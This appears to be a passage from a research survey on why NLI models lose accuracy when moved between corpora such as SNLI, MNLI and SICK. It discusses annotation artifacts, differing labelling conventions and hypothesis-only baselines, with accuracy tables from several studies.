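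Other evidence also suggests that the target's difficulty matters more than the source's. When Calderon and colleagues moved fine-tuned models between MNLI genres, scores on the new genre correlated strongly with the scores of models trained on that genre (a rank correlation of 0.82), but weakly and negatively with scores on the original genre (−0.28). If only one of the two measures is available, they recommend the one that uses the target baseline.

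But a model trained on the target corpus also benefits from that corpus's artifacts, probably more on SNLI than on MNLI. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024) found that models still do best on an NLI test set when trained on a large dataset of the same kind, and attributed this to each dataset's particular style and properties. The reversal disappears if SNLI's artifacts raise the BiLSTM's score by 4.9 points more than MNLI's do, or BERT's score by 1.5 points more.

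For BERT, the finding that MNLI→SNLI is the harder direction depends on which SNLI→MNLI score is used. With Desai and Durrett's 73.5% in place of 75.5%, BERT's SNLI→MNLI gap would be 10.5 points instead of 8.5, and MNLI→SNLI would no longer be harder. The other five models have differences of 3.5 to 4.9 points, too large to attribute to sampling error. Still, the safest reading is that transfer is about equally hard both ways for BERT, and that the threefold difference in the average drops is only weak evidence of which corpus leads models to learn the better rule.

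### What WordNet, ELMo and BERT added

If a model fails on a new corpus because it lacks information about how the words there relate to each other, KIM should have done well. As *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Enhanced with External Knowledge* (2017) describes it, KIM uses outside knowledge to align words across the two sentences, to compare the aligned words, and to combine these comparisons into a judgement.

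KIM had already done well on a test of word knowledge. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training set and replaced one word in each to make a hypothesis. For example, they changed "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar", which contradicts it. ESIM scored 65.6% on these 8,193 pairs and KIM scored 83.5%, though the two were less than a point apart on SNLI's test set. ESIM seemed to be accurate mainly on word pairs from its training data. Its accuracy was 40.2% on pairs that had never occurred in a training contradiction and 98.5% on pairs that had done so at least 100 times.

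In the transfer tests, KIM's advantage over ESIM shrank to only 2.5 points on SNLI→MNLI and 2.1 on MNLI→SNLI. Adding ELMo to ESIM raised its scores by 5.0 and 2.7 points, but ELMo also helped the models trained on the target corpus, so the gaps between ESIM and those models narrowed by only 1.6 and 2.1 points. Missing word relations, at least of the kind WordNet records, are therefore not the main reason ESIM fails on the other corpus. MNLI's longer and more abstract sentences may depend on knowledge WordNet does not contain.

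BERT did much better than ESIM across corpora. It scored 16.3 points higher on SNLI→MNLI and 14.0 higher on MNLI→SNLI, and its accuracy dropped about half as much in both directions. On SNLI's own test set, the two models were only 2.4 points apart. Whatever the cause of the drops, testing on a second corpus can separate models that score almost equally on the first.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that large pretrained language models help with transfer when the corpora are similar enough. They added that condition because BERT did poorly on SICK. Pretraining is the most likely cause of the improvement, though BERT also has a different architecture from ESIM and many more parameters. The improvement also doesn't show that BERT relies less on shortcuts. BERT may use the same give-away words as ESIM but handle unfamiliar sentences better, which would also raise its score on MNLI.

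### Genre variety or different artifacts

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's main explanation was that inference depends partly on genre and context. They noted that SNLI→MNLI gives worse results than MNLI→SNLI, especially for BERT, and took this to show that training on several genres helps. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the comparison ignores MNLI's greater difficulty, and the asymmetry disappears or reverses after adjusting for it. BERT stands out only in relative terms. Its drop for SNLI→MNLI is four times its drop for MNLI→SNLI, the highest ratio of the six models, but the 11.3-point difference between the two drops is the smallest.

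Varied training data could still be useful for other reasons. Glockner and colleagues found that adding MNLI to SNLI's training data raised ESIM's score on their one-word test from 65.6% to 74.9%, a gain they attributed to the larger amount of data, while its score on SNLI's test set fell from 87.9% to 86.3%. In Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's experiment, the same addition changed SNLI accuracy by at most half a point for five of the models and lowered KIM's by 2.4 points. SNLI accuracy doesn't measure how well a model handles text that SNLI does not contain.

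Williams and colleagues' results with single-genre networks suggest that the number of training genres is not the most important factor. A network trained only on telephone conversations did better on government documents than one trained on a similar number of SNLI pairs. Moving between MNLI's genres also lowers performance only slightly. Calderon and colleagues measured an average loss of 2.7 points for fine-tuned models, on a score that combines precision and recall, and about 1.5 points for the two largest. Captions may differ so much from all other kinds of text that a model trained on captions learns little that applies to them.

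All of this fits the artifact explanation equally well. The artifacts probably change little between MNLI's genres, so shortcuts learned on one genre can still work on another. SNLI had different workers and different worked examples. A model that relied on words that give away the label in SNLI would lose accuracy on MNLI even if it understood the new sentences perfectly. In his slides, Talman lists both learned artifacts and failed transfer as weaknesses of current models, and notes that artifacts inflate scores on NLI tasks.

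BERT's gap of 8.5 points on MNLI could come entirely from lost shortcuts, entirely from unfamiliar text, or from a mixture of the two. The design cannot separate these explanations because SNLI and MNLI differ in subject matter, vocabulary, writers and artifacts, and the average premise grows from 14 words to 22. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis did not measure any artifact, either by checking how well SNLI's give-away words predict labels in MNLI or by dividing the MNLI examples by whether those words point to the right label.

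Later authors have drawn firmer conclusions from the same numbers. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) cites BERT's decline outside its training corpus, and a later experiment on sentences corrupted until they were meaningless, as evidence that such models match surface patterns instead of reasoning about meaning. The experiment is much better evidence than the decline, because a model that understood the task should not score well on nonsense. BERT trained on MNLI lost 3.6 points on SNLI, but a model that reasoned about meaning could lose as much if it had seldom read photo captions like those in SNLI.

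## When two corpora label the same relation differently

A model can lose accuracy on a new corpus because the people who labelled it understood "contradiction" differently, and such a loss need not involve a shortcut. BERT trained on MNLI scored 25 points lower on SICK than on SNLI. Unfamiliar sentences do not explain the low scores on SICK very well, because its sentences, like SNLI's, come from captions of everyday scenes, and its makers simplified them.

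### How people labelled SICK

Marelli, Menini and colleagues (2014), in *A SICK cure for the evaluation of compositional distributional semantic models*, introduced SICK to test models that work out a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its words. According to Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, SICK's makers first simplified each caption by removing names, modal verbs and references to time, and made it a complete sentence. They then applied rules to produce three new sentences from it, for example by making an active sentence passive or adding a negation. A native speaker removed the ungrammatical results. Finally, they paired the sentences, and five crowd workers judged each pair.

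Nobody wrote SICK's hypotheses to fit a label, so its three labels are not equally common. Of its 9,927 pairs, 5,605 are neutral (56%), 2,857 are entailments (29%) and 1,465 are contradictions (15%). In SNLI and MNLI, each label covers about a third of the pairs. The imbalance gives SICK a high majority baseline, which most of the transferred models failed to reach.

### One scene or two

An SNLI worker wrote all three hypotheses about one photograph, so a hypothesis that did not fit that photograph was false. SICK's workers saw two sentences and a short example of each label, but were not told where the sentences came from. They had to decide whether "a child" in one sentence was the same child as in the other.

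Such differences in labeling matter for some of the errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis picked at random from their results. In one, the premise is "A young child is running outside over the fallen leaves", and in the hypothesis a young child is "lying down on a gravel road that is covered with dead ...". SICK labels the pair neutral, since there may be two children. BERT trained on SNLI predicted "contradiction", which is correct if both sentences describe the same child at the same moment. BERT trained on MNLI also predicted "contradiction" for a pair that SICK labels neutral, in which a cowboy and a cowgirl each ride a horse around a barrel. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis concluded that SICK has a narrower notion of contradiction, closer to the logical one. In SNLI, two sentences contradict each other if they describe different states of affairs.

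*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) describes an even stronger assumption behind labels in caption corpora such as SNLI, that the premise mentions everything important in the picture. Under this assumption, if a caption mentions only a boy in a pool, the hypothesis "A dog is in the pool" is false, even though a boy and a dog can share a pool.

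Because SICK has so many neutral pairs, these assumptions can lower a model's score substantially. A model that labeled half of the neutral pairs as contradictions and got everything else right would score only 72%.

Different labeling conventions do not explain other errors. BERT trained on SNLI also answered "contradiction" for "The man is being knocked off of a horse" and "Someone is falling off a horse", which SICK labels as entailment. Assuming that both sentences describe the same scene only makes the entailment more obvious. The same model answered "neutral" for "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard", which contradict each other under either convention. In SNLI, the negations that give away the label occur in the hypothesis, but here "no one" is in the premise, so reliance on that shortcut could explain the error.

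A shortcut and a labeling convention sometimes lead to the same answer. One SICK premise describes a man in a purple hat operating a video camera, and its hypothesis is "There is no man with a camera studying the subject". SICK labels the pair neutral, but BERT predicted contradiction. It may have followed the convention of treating both sentences as descriptions of one scene, or the shortcut of associating "no" with contradiction. Of the ten errors that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list for SNLI-trained models on SICK, three are neutral pairs that the model labeled contradictions. That is a tiny sample, but it suggests that the convention is only part of the problem.

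### SICK's errors and their correction

SICK's labels don't consistently treat paired sentences as describing the same person. The pair about the cowboy and the cowgirl is labeled neutral, but a pair about a blond child and a dark-haired child going down a slide is labeled a contradiction. *NeuralLog* (2021) gives another example, in which a man folding a tortilla and a man unfolding one are labeled neutral, while a man playing a guitar and a man not playing one are labeled a contradiction. Either label is reasonable, depending on whether the two men are the same person.

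If two sentences cannot both be true, each should contradict the other, whichever comes first. SICK's workers judged each pair in both directions, and for some pairs they saw a contradiction in only one. Kalouli and colleagues attribute most of these cases to phrases such as "a man", for which the workers had no guideline. Kalouli, Buis and colleagues also found several problems with annotation guidelines in an annotation experiment, reported in *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (2019).

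Researchers have been correcting SICK for years. In *Textual Inference* (2017), Kalouli, Real and de Paiva checked its labels by hand. *MonaLog* (2019) describes a partly corrected version with 3,016 pairs, 409 of which have new labels. A second team reviewed about 400 of these corrections and found problems with roughly 100.

In the 2022 study, Kalouli and colleagues revised the whole corpus. They kept an original label if enough of five logic-based programs gave the same one, and spent two years labelling the remaining 3,138 pairs themselves. Their guidelines were to assume, where possible, that both sentences describe the same people and the same event. They gave each pair a strict label, and added a common-sense label where the two differed. The strict label differed from the original for 1,064 pairs, and another 112 pairs were ungrammatical or absurd. Two thirds of the changes (699)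 were from neutral to contradiction. In one such pair, a man, a woman and two girls are walking on a beach in one sentence and sitting on it in the other.

The revision makes it possible to measure how much a change of labels alone lowers accuracy. Kalouli and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on SICK's original labels, then scored them on SICK's test set twice, once with the original labels and once with the strict ones. Accuracies are in percent.

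| Labels used for scoring | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.3 | 90.5 |
| Revised | 80.6 | 83.9 |
| Revised, only pairs whose label changed | 20.1 | 19.5 |

The first two rows use the same sentences and the same model outputs, so the losses of 4.7 and 6.6 points come entirely from the labels. These losses are much smaller than the 33.5 points BERT loses between SNLI and SICK, but they probably understate the effect of the convention. Kalouli and colleagues automatically accepted 4,274 neutral labels because all five programs also output "neutral". Most of these programs do so whenever they find no proof of entailment or contradiction. A person who assumes that both sentences describe the same scene might label many of those pairs contradictions.

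They also tested the models trained on SICK on SNLI. Training on the revised labels made almost no difference to RoBERTa, which went from 52.2% to 52.3%, and BERT fell from 44.8% to 43.4%. The revised labels should have helped if the convention were the main obstacle, so this is evidence that the convention doesn't explain the whole drop. It isn't strong evidence, because only about a tenth of the labels had changed. SNLI also contains many hypotheses without a verb, such as "boy in field", which SICK excludes.

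Bowman and colleagues, however, found that after further training on SICK, their SNLI-trained network scored 9.5 points higher on SICK than a network trained on SICK alone. The network had evidently learned something useful for SICK from SNLI that its low score before the further training did not show. Merging neutral and contradiction into a single label could help show how much the convention matters, since most of the revised labels changed from one of those two to the other. The majority baseline on SICK would then rise to 71%.

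### Stronger models on SICK

*MorphNLI* (Negru, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models on SICK and MNLI, including RoBERTa-large, a stronger pretrained model than BERT-base, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model that was not fine-tuned on either corpus. Accuracies are in percent.

| Model | SICK | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large trained on SICK | 90.6 | 53.0 |
| RoBERTa-large trained on MNLI | 56.6 | 89.9 |
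| GPT-4o | 60.4 | 83.6 |

RoBERTa-large scores about 90% on both MNLI and SICK when it is trained and tested on the same corpus, so the two are about equally difficult for it. When trained on MNLI and tested on SICK, it scores 33.3 points lower than it does on MNLI, and 34.0 points lower than the same model trained on SICK. A difference in difficulty therefore cannot explain the drop.

RoBERTa-large also scores 5.9 points higher than Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's BERT-base on MNLI, but only 1.6 points higher on SICK (the two studies used different portions of SICK). A better model should handle new sentences better, but it has no information about the different convention SICK's workers used. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, did slightly better on SICK than GPT-4o (62.3%), despite doing worse on MNLI (79.7%).

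Negru and colleagues tried to improve transfer by breaking each problem into steps. A language model turns the premise into the hypothesis through small edits, and an NLI model labels each edit. The first label other than entailment becomes the answer. For RoBERTa, this raised SICK→MNLI accuracy from 53.0% to 58.3%, but the best MNLI→SICK result was 57.9%, up from 56.6%. Smaller steps may make the reasoning easier, but they give the model no information about what SICK's workers meant by contradiction.

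Negru and colleagues also read GPT-4o's explanations for 20 SICK pairs. In six of them, GPT-4o wrongly treated the two sentences as describing the same situation. In one case, the premise was about a dog with its head in a gift bag, and the hypothesis was about a red and brown dog that was not digging its nose into one. GPT-4o took them for the same dog and answered "contradiction". The six cases don't show how often this happens across SICK, because they chose 15 of the 20 pairs from those that RoBERTa had misclassified with their method, without it, or both.

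GPT-4o may have picked up the assumption that both sentences describe the same situation from SNLI, which was probably in its training data. It may also just be a natural way to read two similar sentences. For a Japanese version of SICK, *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity* (2022) describes instructions that told annotators to make this assumption so that they would label contradictions consistently. Even then, all three annotators agreed on only 70.1% of the pairs.

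### Disagreement within SNLI and MNLI

People also disagree about pairs in SNLI and MNLI. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), Pavlick and Kwiatkowski took 100 pairs from each of five corpora, including these two, and asked 50 people per pair to rate on a slider how likely the hypothesis was. To test whether the ratings scattered around one true value or formed separate groups, they fitted both patterns to some of the ratings and checked which better predicted ten others. A single value was enough for most pairs, but separate groups gave better predictions for some. More ratings would not settle those pairs, because people consistently read them in different ways.

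Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 development pairs on which only three of the original five workers had agreed. In one pair, the premise describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". The original label was entailment, by three votes to two, but 93 of the 100 new workers chose neutral. The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs in this collection, called ChaosNLI, or 3.8% of SNLI's whole development set and 5.1% of MNLI's.

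If the labels on which at least four workers agreed are right, correcting the 5.1% of MNLI labels that are wrong can raise a score on MNLI by at most 5.1 points. SNLI-trained BERT would then score at most 80.6% instead of 75.5%, still 9.8 points below its accuracy on SNLI. When BERT is trained on MNLI and tested on SNLI, corrections can add at most 3.8 points, slightly more than its whole drop of 3.6, but it would gain that much only if it gave the new label on every corrected pair.

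The real effect of label differences is probably much smaller. Nie and colleagues scored a BERT-base model trained on both corpora against the old and new labels. On the pairs they had relabelled, switching to the new labels raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 72.9% for SNLI and lowered it from 59.9% to 55.9% for MNLI. Each change amounts to about half a point across the full development set.

Models are less accurate on pairs that annotators disagree about. Most of the models Nie and colleagues tested scored around 90% on the relabelled pairs with the most agreement and no more than 60% on those with the least. But pairs with only three matching votes are about as common in SNLI's development set (15%) as in MNLI's (16%). They lower accuracy on both corpora, so much of their effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. A difference in labelling convention does not cancel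 out, because it makes answers that were right on the source corpus wrong on the target.

### Do SNLI and MNLI use the same convention?

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis assumed that the labels mean the same in SNLI and MNLI because the instructions were nearly identical. Negru and colleagues disagree, and write that the assumption of a single scene applies in SNLI but not in SICK or MNLI. If they are right, part of the drop between SNLI and MNLI also comes from differences in what the labels mean.

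The transfer results favour Talman and Chatzikyriakidis. If MNLI followed SICK's convention, training on MNLI should help a model on SICK and hurt it on SNLI. Instead, BERT trained on MNLI loses about eight times as much accuracy on SICK as on SNLI, and it labelled the cowboy and cowgirl pair a contradiction. Adding MNLI to SNLI's training data also left BERT's accuracy on SNLI almost unchanged, although conflicting labels might have lowered it. That result is weaker evidence, because a model could learn to recognise captions and apply a separate convention to them.

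SNLI and MNLI may still differ slightly in practice. One SNLI contradiction pairs a sentence about a man with a tattoo on his arm with "A man with no tattoos is getting a massage". The two sentences contradict each other only if they describe the same man. In an MNLI contradiction, the two sentences place a children's centre called The Ark in different streets. The name makes clear that both sentences are about the same place, so a model can learn this example without learning to treat "a man" in two sentences as the same person.

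Some errors on SNLI fit this account. HBMP trained on MNLI labeled a pair about a person waterskiing and a dog waterskiing as neutral, while SNLI's workers had labeled it a contradiction. But if the model had learned a much narrower notion of contradiction from MNLI, most of its errors should be contradictions labeled as neutral. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis list nine different errors for MNLI→SNLI, of which two are contradictions labeled as neutral and three are neutral pairs labeled as contradictions. Differences in labeling conventions therefore probably explain little of the loss of accuracy between SNLI and MNLI, and the main candidates are unfamiliar text and changed artifacts.

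## Which artifacts SNLI and MNLI share

If labelling differences explain little of the drop in accuracy between SNLI and MNLI, the extent to which the two corpora share artifacts matters. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on the source corpus and tested on the target can measure this directly. If it beats chance on the target, some of the features that predict labels in the source must also predict them in the target.

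Belinkov and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only classifier on SNLI and tested it on other datasets. Its accuracy was below the majority baseline on every dataset except MNLI, where it scored roughly 45%, about 10 points above the baseline. On SPR, a dataset converted from annotations of word roles, it was less than half as accurate as a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SPR.

Belinkov and colleagues write that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI did roughly 20% worse on MNLI than one trained on MNLI. They probably mean 20% in relative terms, because its 45% accuracy is about a fifth lower than the 55.5% Poliak and colleagues got with a similar classifier trained on MNLI. The majority baseline is 35.5%, so the clues learned from SNLI add about 10 points on MNLI, while MNLI's own clues add about 20. By this estimate, a model can learn from SNLI about half of what MNLI's hypotheses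 reveal about the labels.

The true overlap could be larger. A reviewer pointed out to Belinkov and colleagues that two corpora may share an artifact but express it in different words, which this check can miss. They replied that their classifier may recognise some of these cases because it uses pretrained word vectors, which are similar for related words.

### The overlap measured by AUC

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, ran the same check in both directions with a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC for "contradiction" is the probability that the classifier gives a higher contradiction score to a randomly chosen hypothesis with that label than to a randomly chosen hypothesis with another label. A value of 1 means that it always ranks such pairs correctly, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, the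 clues lead it to rank more pairs wrongly than correctly. They averaged the AUC over the three labels and over five training runs of their classifier, a small recurrent network.

| Hypothesis-only classifier trained on | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | SICK | JOCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.850 | 0.631 | 0.640 | 0.625 | 0.508 |
| MNLI | 0.648 | 0.725 | 0.725 | 0.608 | 0.459 |

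Artifacts learned from either corpus clearly help a classifier predict labels on the other. On MNLI, the SNLI-trained classifier's AUC exceeds chance by about 60% as much as the MNLI-trained classifier's, which is close to the estimate of one half from accuracy. On SNLI, the MNLI-trained classifier's AUC exceeds chance by only about 40% as much as the SNLI-trained classifier's. The shared artifacts raise AUC by a similar amount on both corpora (0.13 to 0.15), but SNLI has many more artifacts of its own.

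This affects which direction of transfer looks harder. The hypothesis-only classifier trained on the target corpus beats the transferred one by 0.20 AUC on SNLI but by only 0.09 on MNLI. The target-baseline gap therefore probably overstates the difficulty of MNLI→SNLI more than SNLI→MNLI. AUC does not convert into points of accuracy, so it is unclear from these figures whether the effect is large enough to remove the reversal found for the six models.

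### Why SICK seems to give two answers

The two studies appear to disagree about SICK. Belinkov and colleagues' SNLI-trained classifier scored below the majority baseline on it, but Zhang, Bai and colleagues found an AUC of 0.625, almost as high as on MNLI.

AUC and the comparison with the majority baseline disagree on SICK because 56% of its pairs are neutral. A classifier trained on SNLI, where each label covers a third of the examples, is likely to answer "neutral" much less often than that. If it correctly labels half of the examples with each label, its accuracy on SICK is 50%. That is well above the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three labels, but below the 56% from always answering "neutral". AUC does not depend on how common the labels are, so it can reveal useful clues that a comparison with the majority baseline can hide. MNLI's labels are almost equally common, so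 the two measures agree there.

Belinkov and colleagues went too far, at least for SICK, in concluding that the target datasets on which their classifier fell below the baseline have different artifacts from SNLI. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found that clues from SNLI and MNLI worked on SICK, which they had not expected because nobody wrote SICK's sentences to fit a label. Negation may partly explain this, because the SICK sentences made by negating another sentence often contradict the original.

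### JOCI, where the clues stop working

JOCI is the only target in the table on which SNLI's clues don't help. Zhang, Duh and colleagues built it in *Ordinal Common-sense Inference* (2016) to cover inferences that people can judge but would seldom think of writing. They turned statements from newspaper text into templates, such as a person borrowing something from a library, and linked the templates to nouns such as "book". To make a hypothesis, they filled in a template with a noun from the premise. Three workers rated how likely each hypothesis was on a five-point scale from "very likely" to "impossible", and the middle rating became its label.

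In one pair, the premise describes a woman in blue denim sitting among pigeons, and the hypothesis is "People are made of the denim". All three workers rated the hypothesis impossible, but it doesn't contain "nobody" or "sleeping", which a classifier trained on SNLI could use to predict contradiction.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested on a part of JOCI whose premises all come from SNLI's training set, and converted its ratings into the three NLI labels. Only the hypotheses are new, and the SNLI-trained classifier's AUC falls from 0.850 to 0.508. This is good evidence that the clues come from how people wrote SNLI's hypotheses, although JOCI's generated hypotheses also differ in vocabulary. The MNLI-trained classifier scores 0.459, slightly worse than chance, so a model that relied on MNLI's clues would, on average, do a little worse on JOCI than one that ignored them.

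A model that learned no shortcuts from SNLI could still lose accuracy on JOCI, because JOCI's hypotheses are often odd sentences and its labels come from ratings of likelihood. MNLI has neither problem, but it shares some of SNLI's clues, so testing on it can miss shortcuts that rely on them.

### ANLI and the effect of selecting examples

Artifacts also carry over from a third crowdsourced corpus to SNLI and MNLI. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) introduced ANLI, for which workers wrote hypotheses to fit a given label while trying to fool a model. Nie and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on hypotheses alone. ANLI has a separate test set for each of its three rounds of collection.

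| Hypotheses used for training | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 71.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 33.1 | 29.4 | 32.2 |
| ANLI only | 47.0 | 51.9 | 54.5 | 51.0 | 42.6 | 41.5 |

RoBERTa trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scores 47.0% on SNLI, where the majority baseline is 34.3%. On MNLI it scores 51.9% and 54.5%, where the baselines are about 35%. ANLI's workers seem to have kept some of the writing habits found in SNLI and MNLI, even though they were trying to write difficult examples and worked mostly from Wikipedia passages several sentences long. Nie, Williams and colleagues suggest that contradictions may contain more negation in ANLI too.

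Yet the classifier trained on SNLI and MNLI does no better than chance on ANLI. If artifacts carry over from ANLI to the other two corpora, they should also carry over in the opposite direction. They probably don't because ANLI's test sets contain only examples misclassified by a model whose training data included SNLI and MNLI. Such a model would seldom have misclassified an example in which "never" correctly signalled a contradiction. ANLI's training set also includes examples that the models got right, so such clues could survive there. The chance-level scores therefore reflect how Nie, Williams and colleagues selected the test examples, and do not show that ANLI's writers had different habits.

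### Shared habits in different words

Comparing the words that give away the labels in SNLI and MNLI can show which clues the two corpora share. *HypoNLI* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) lists the words and phrases most strongly tied to a label in the training hypotheses. The table gives the three strongest words for each label and the percentage of hypotheses containing each word that have that label. Each word occurs in at least 500 hypotheses in SNLI or 200 in MNLI.

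| Label | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors (78.8), sport (75.1), instrument (74.4) | Several (54.7), Yes (54.4), various (53.7) |
| Neutral | vacation (91.0), winning (89.9), favorite (88.7) | addition (69.6), also (68.6), locals (65.7) |
| Contradiction | Nobody (99.7), No (95.8), cats (93.4) | None (85.4), refused (80.5), never (79.0) |

MNLI's clues are weaker than SNLI's for every label, and "nobody" is the only word among the top five for the same label in both corpora. It signals contradiction in 77.1% of cases in MNLI. Many of SNLI's other top words come from the subject matter of photographs.

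SNLI's and MNLI's writers had more similar habits than vocabularies. Negation signals contradiction in both corpora, and in MNLI the phrase "There are no" does so in 92.4% of cases. Vague quantities, which Gururangan and colleagues found in SNLI's entailments, appear in MNLI as "Several" and "various". For neutral hypotheses, SNLI's writers added superlatives such as "favorite" and reasons the premise didn't support. MNLI's list includes the superlative "the most popular" and "because he was", which introduces the same kind of reason. A shortcut based on negation should thus still work on the other corpus, while one based on "cats" or "vacation" should mostly fail.

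However, lists of the strongest words can misrepresent the overlap because SNLI's clues are spread over a large vocabulary. Proebsting and Poliak trained a simple classifier on only the ten most informative words in SNLI, and it barely beat the majority baseline. Much of the overlap may be in weaker clues that such lists omit.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) trained hypothesis-only BERT classifiers on each of several versions of SNLI written by language models and tested them on all the others. The results show how strongly artifacts can overlap when the captions and instructions stay the same. Accuracies are in percent.

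| Trained on hypotheses by | SNLI's workers | Llama 2 | Mistral | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI's workers | 72 | 70 | 65 | 88 |
| Llama 2 | 58 | 91 | 70 | 81 |
| Mistral | 51 | 77 | 86 | 72 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 73 | 68 | 96 |

The classifier trained on SNLI scores 16 points higher on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own. GPT-4 used some of the same words that predict the label in the crowd workers' hypotheses, but far more often. "Interacting", which signals entailment in both sets, occurs 34 times in the SNLI hypotheses and 1,377 times in an equally large set by GPT-4. A model that relies on shortcuts learned from SNLI would therefore be more accurate on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's.

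### Clues that need both sentences

A hypothesis-only classifier can find only clues that lie entirely in the hypothesis. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) argue that a low score from such a classifier therefore does not show that a dataset is free of artifacts. They demonstrate this with versions of SNLI that contain an obvious artifact. In one, they made three copies of each example, gave each copy a different label, and replaced its premise with the name of that label. Each hypothesis then occurs equally often with every label, so a hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, while a model that sees the premise can label every example correctly.

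A classifier given only the premises would detect that trick. A second version splits the clue between the sentences by adding one code letter to the premise and another to the hypothesis. The table shows the label for each combination.

| Letter in the premise | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| C | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
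| E | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each letter occurs once with every label, so a model can't use one letter alone to predict the label better than chance, but it can always predict the label from both letters without understanding the sentences.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such clues in the real SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. Adding the noun solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only version got wrong. In one example, the noun is "camera" and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". With the noun, BERT correctly answers "contradiction", apparently because children in captions tend to smile at cameras. Feng and colleagues count all of this gain as artifacts because one noun appears useless to a person. This is debatable, since the noun does carry some of the premise's meaning in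 another of their examples, where it is "train" and the hypothesis is about a boy playing with toys.

In transfer tests, hypothesis-only results therefore set a lower limit on what two corpora share. Hypothesis-only tests cannot detect a shared artifact in lexical overlap, for instance, because overlap depends on both sentences. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, reports that two language models scored between 21% and 29% when they saw only the hypotheses, below the 33.3% expected from guessing. These scores suggest that the models found no easy clue in the hypotheses, but they give no information about clues that involve both sentences. They are therefore not enough to support the paper's conclusion that the dataset is robust against simple artifacts and requires reasoning over both sentences.

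### Do models that see both sentences use the clues?

*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) notes that a high hypothesis-only score does not prove that ordinary NLI models use the same clues. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that allow cheating. Someone who sees only half of each example has to cheat, but someone who sees the whole example may learn the task properly.

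They tested this on SNLI by rewriting premises by hand so that the correct label changed, while keeping the hypotheses the same. They chose test examples that a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or a simple bag-of-words model had labelled correctly, since these were the most likely to contain artifacts. In one example, the hypothesis is "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". In the original premise, the girl is walking an ox in a green field. In the new one, she is riding it through the Sahara, which changes the label from contradiction to entailment. They used 50 examples for each of the six possible label changes.

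RoBERTa-base, trained on SNLI with both sentences, averaged 73% on the 300 edited examples. A bag-of-words model also given both sentences scored only 16%. RoBERTa clearly uses the premise, even when the hypothesis contains clues to a different label. But the edits lowered its accuracy by about 18 points from the 91% it scores on SNLI's ordinary test set. Some of that drop may come from disputable labels, as the two researchers did not always agree on them. RoBERTa did worst on examples changed from neutral to entailment, with 42%, possibly because it still treated added details as a sign of "neutral" even though the new premise confirmed them. With only 50 examples, that figure has a standard error of 7 points.

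*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues, 2023) tests automatically whether a model uses the premise. The test takes examples that the model had labelled "entailment" or "contradiction" and replaces each premise with one from another random example. The new pair should nearly always be neutral, so a model that uses the premise should change its answer. Twelve models trained on MNLI did so in only 46.9% to 81.8% of cases. Models trained on RTE, a smaller two-label corpus with weaker clues in its hypotheses, did so in at least 97%.

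On MNLI, RoBERTa-base changed its answer 73.4% of the time, almost the same as its average on the edited SNLI examples. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but in each the model failed to follow the new premise in roughly a quarter of cases. Srikanth and Rudinger stress that the model usually used the premise, while Elazar and colleagues stress that it often did not. Both descriptions are consistent with a model that relies partly on the hypothesis.

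Elazar and colleagues left SNLI out because only 70% of the 50 randomly combined SNLI pairs they checked by hand were neutral, compared with 100% for MNLI. Many SNLI captions are about a man, a woman or a boy, so two random captions often seem to describe the same person doing incompatible things, which counts as a contradiction under SNLI's convention. The labelling of SICK raises a similar issue. Elazar and colleagues also warn that a model could do almost perfectly on their test by relying on lexical overlap, since a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

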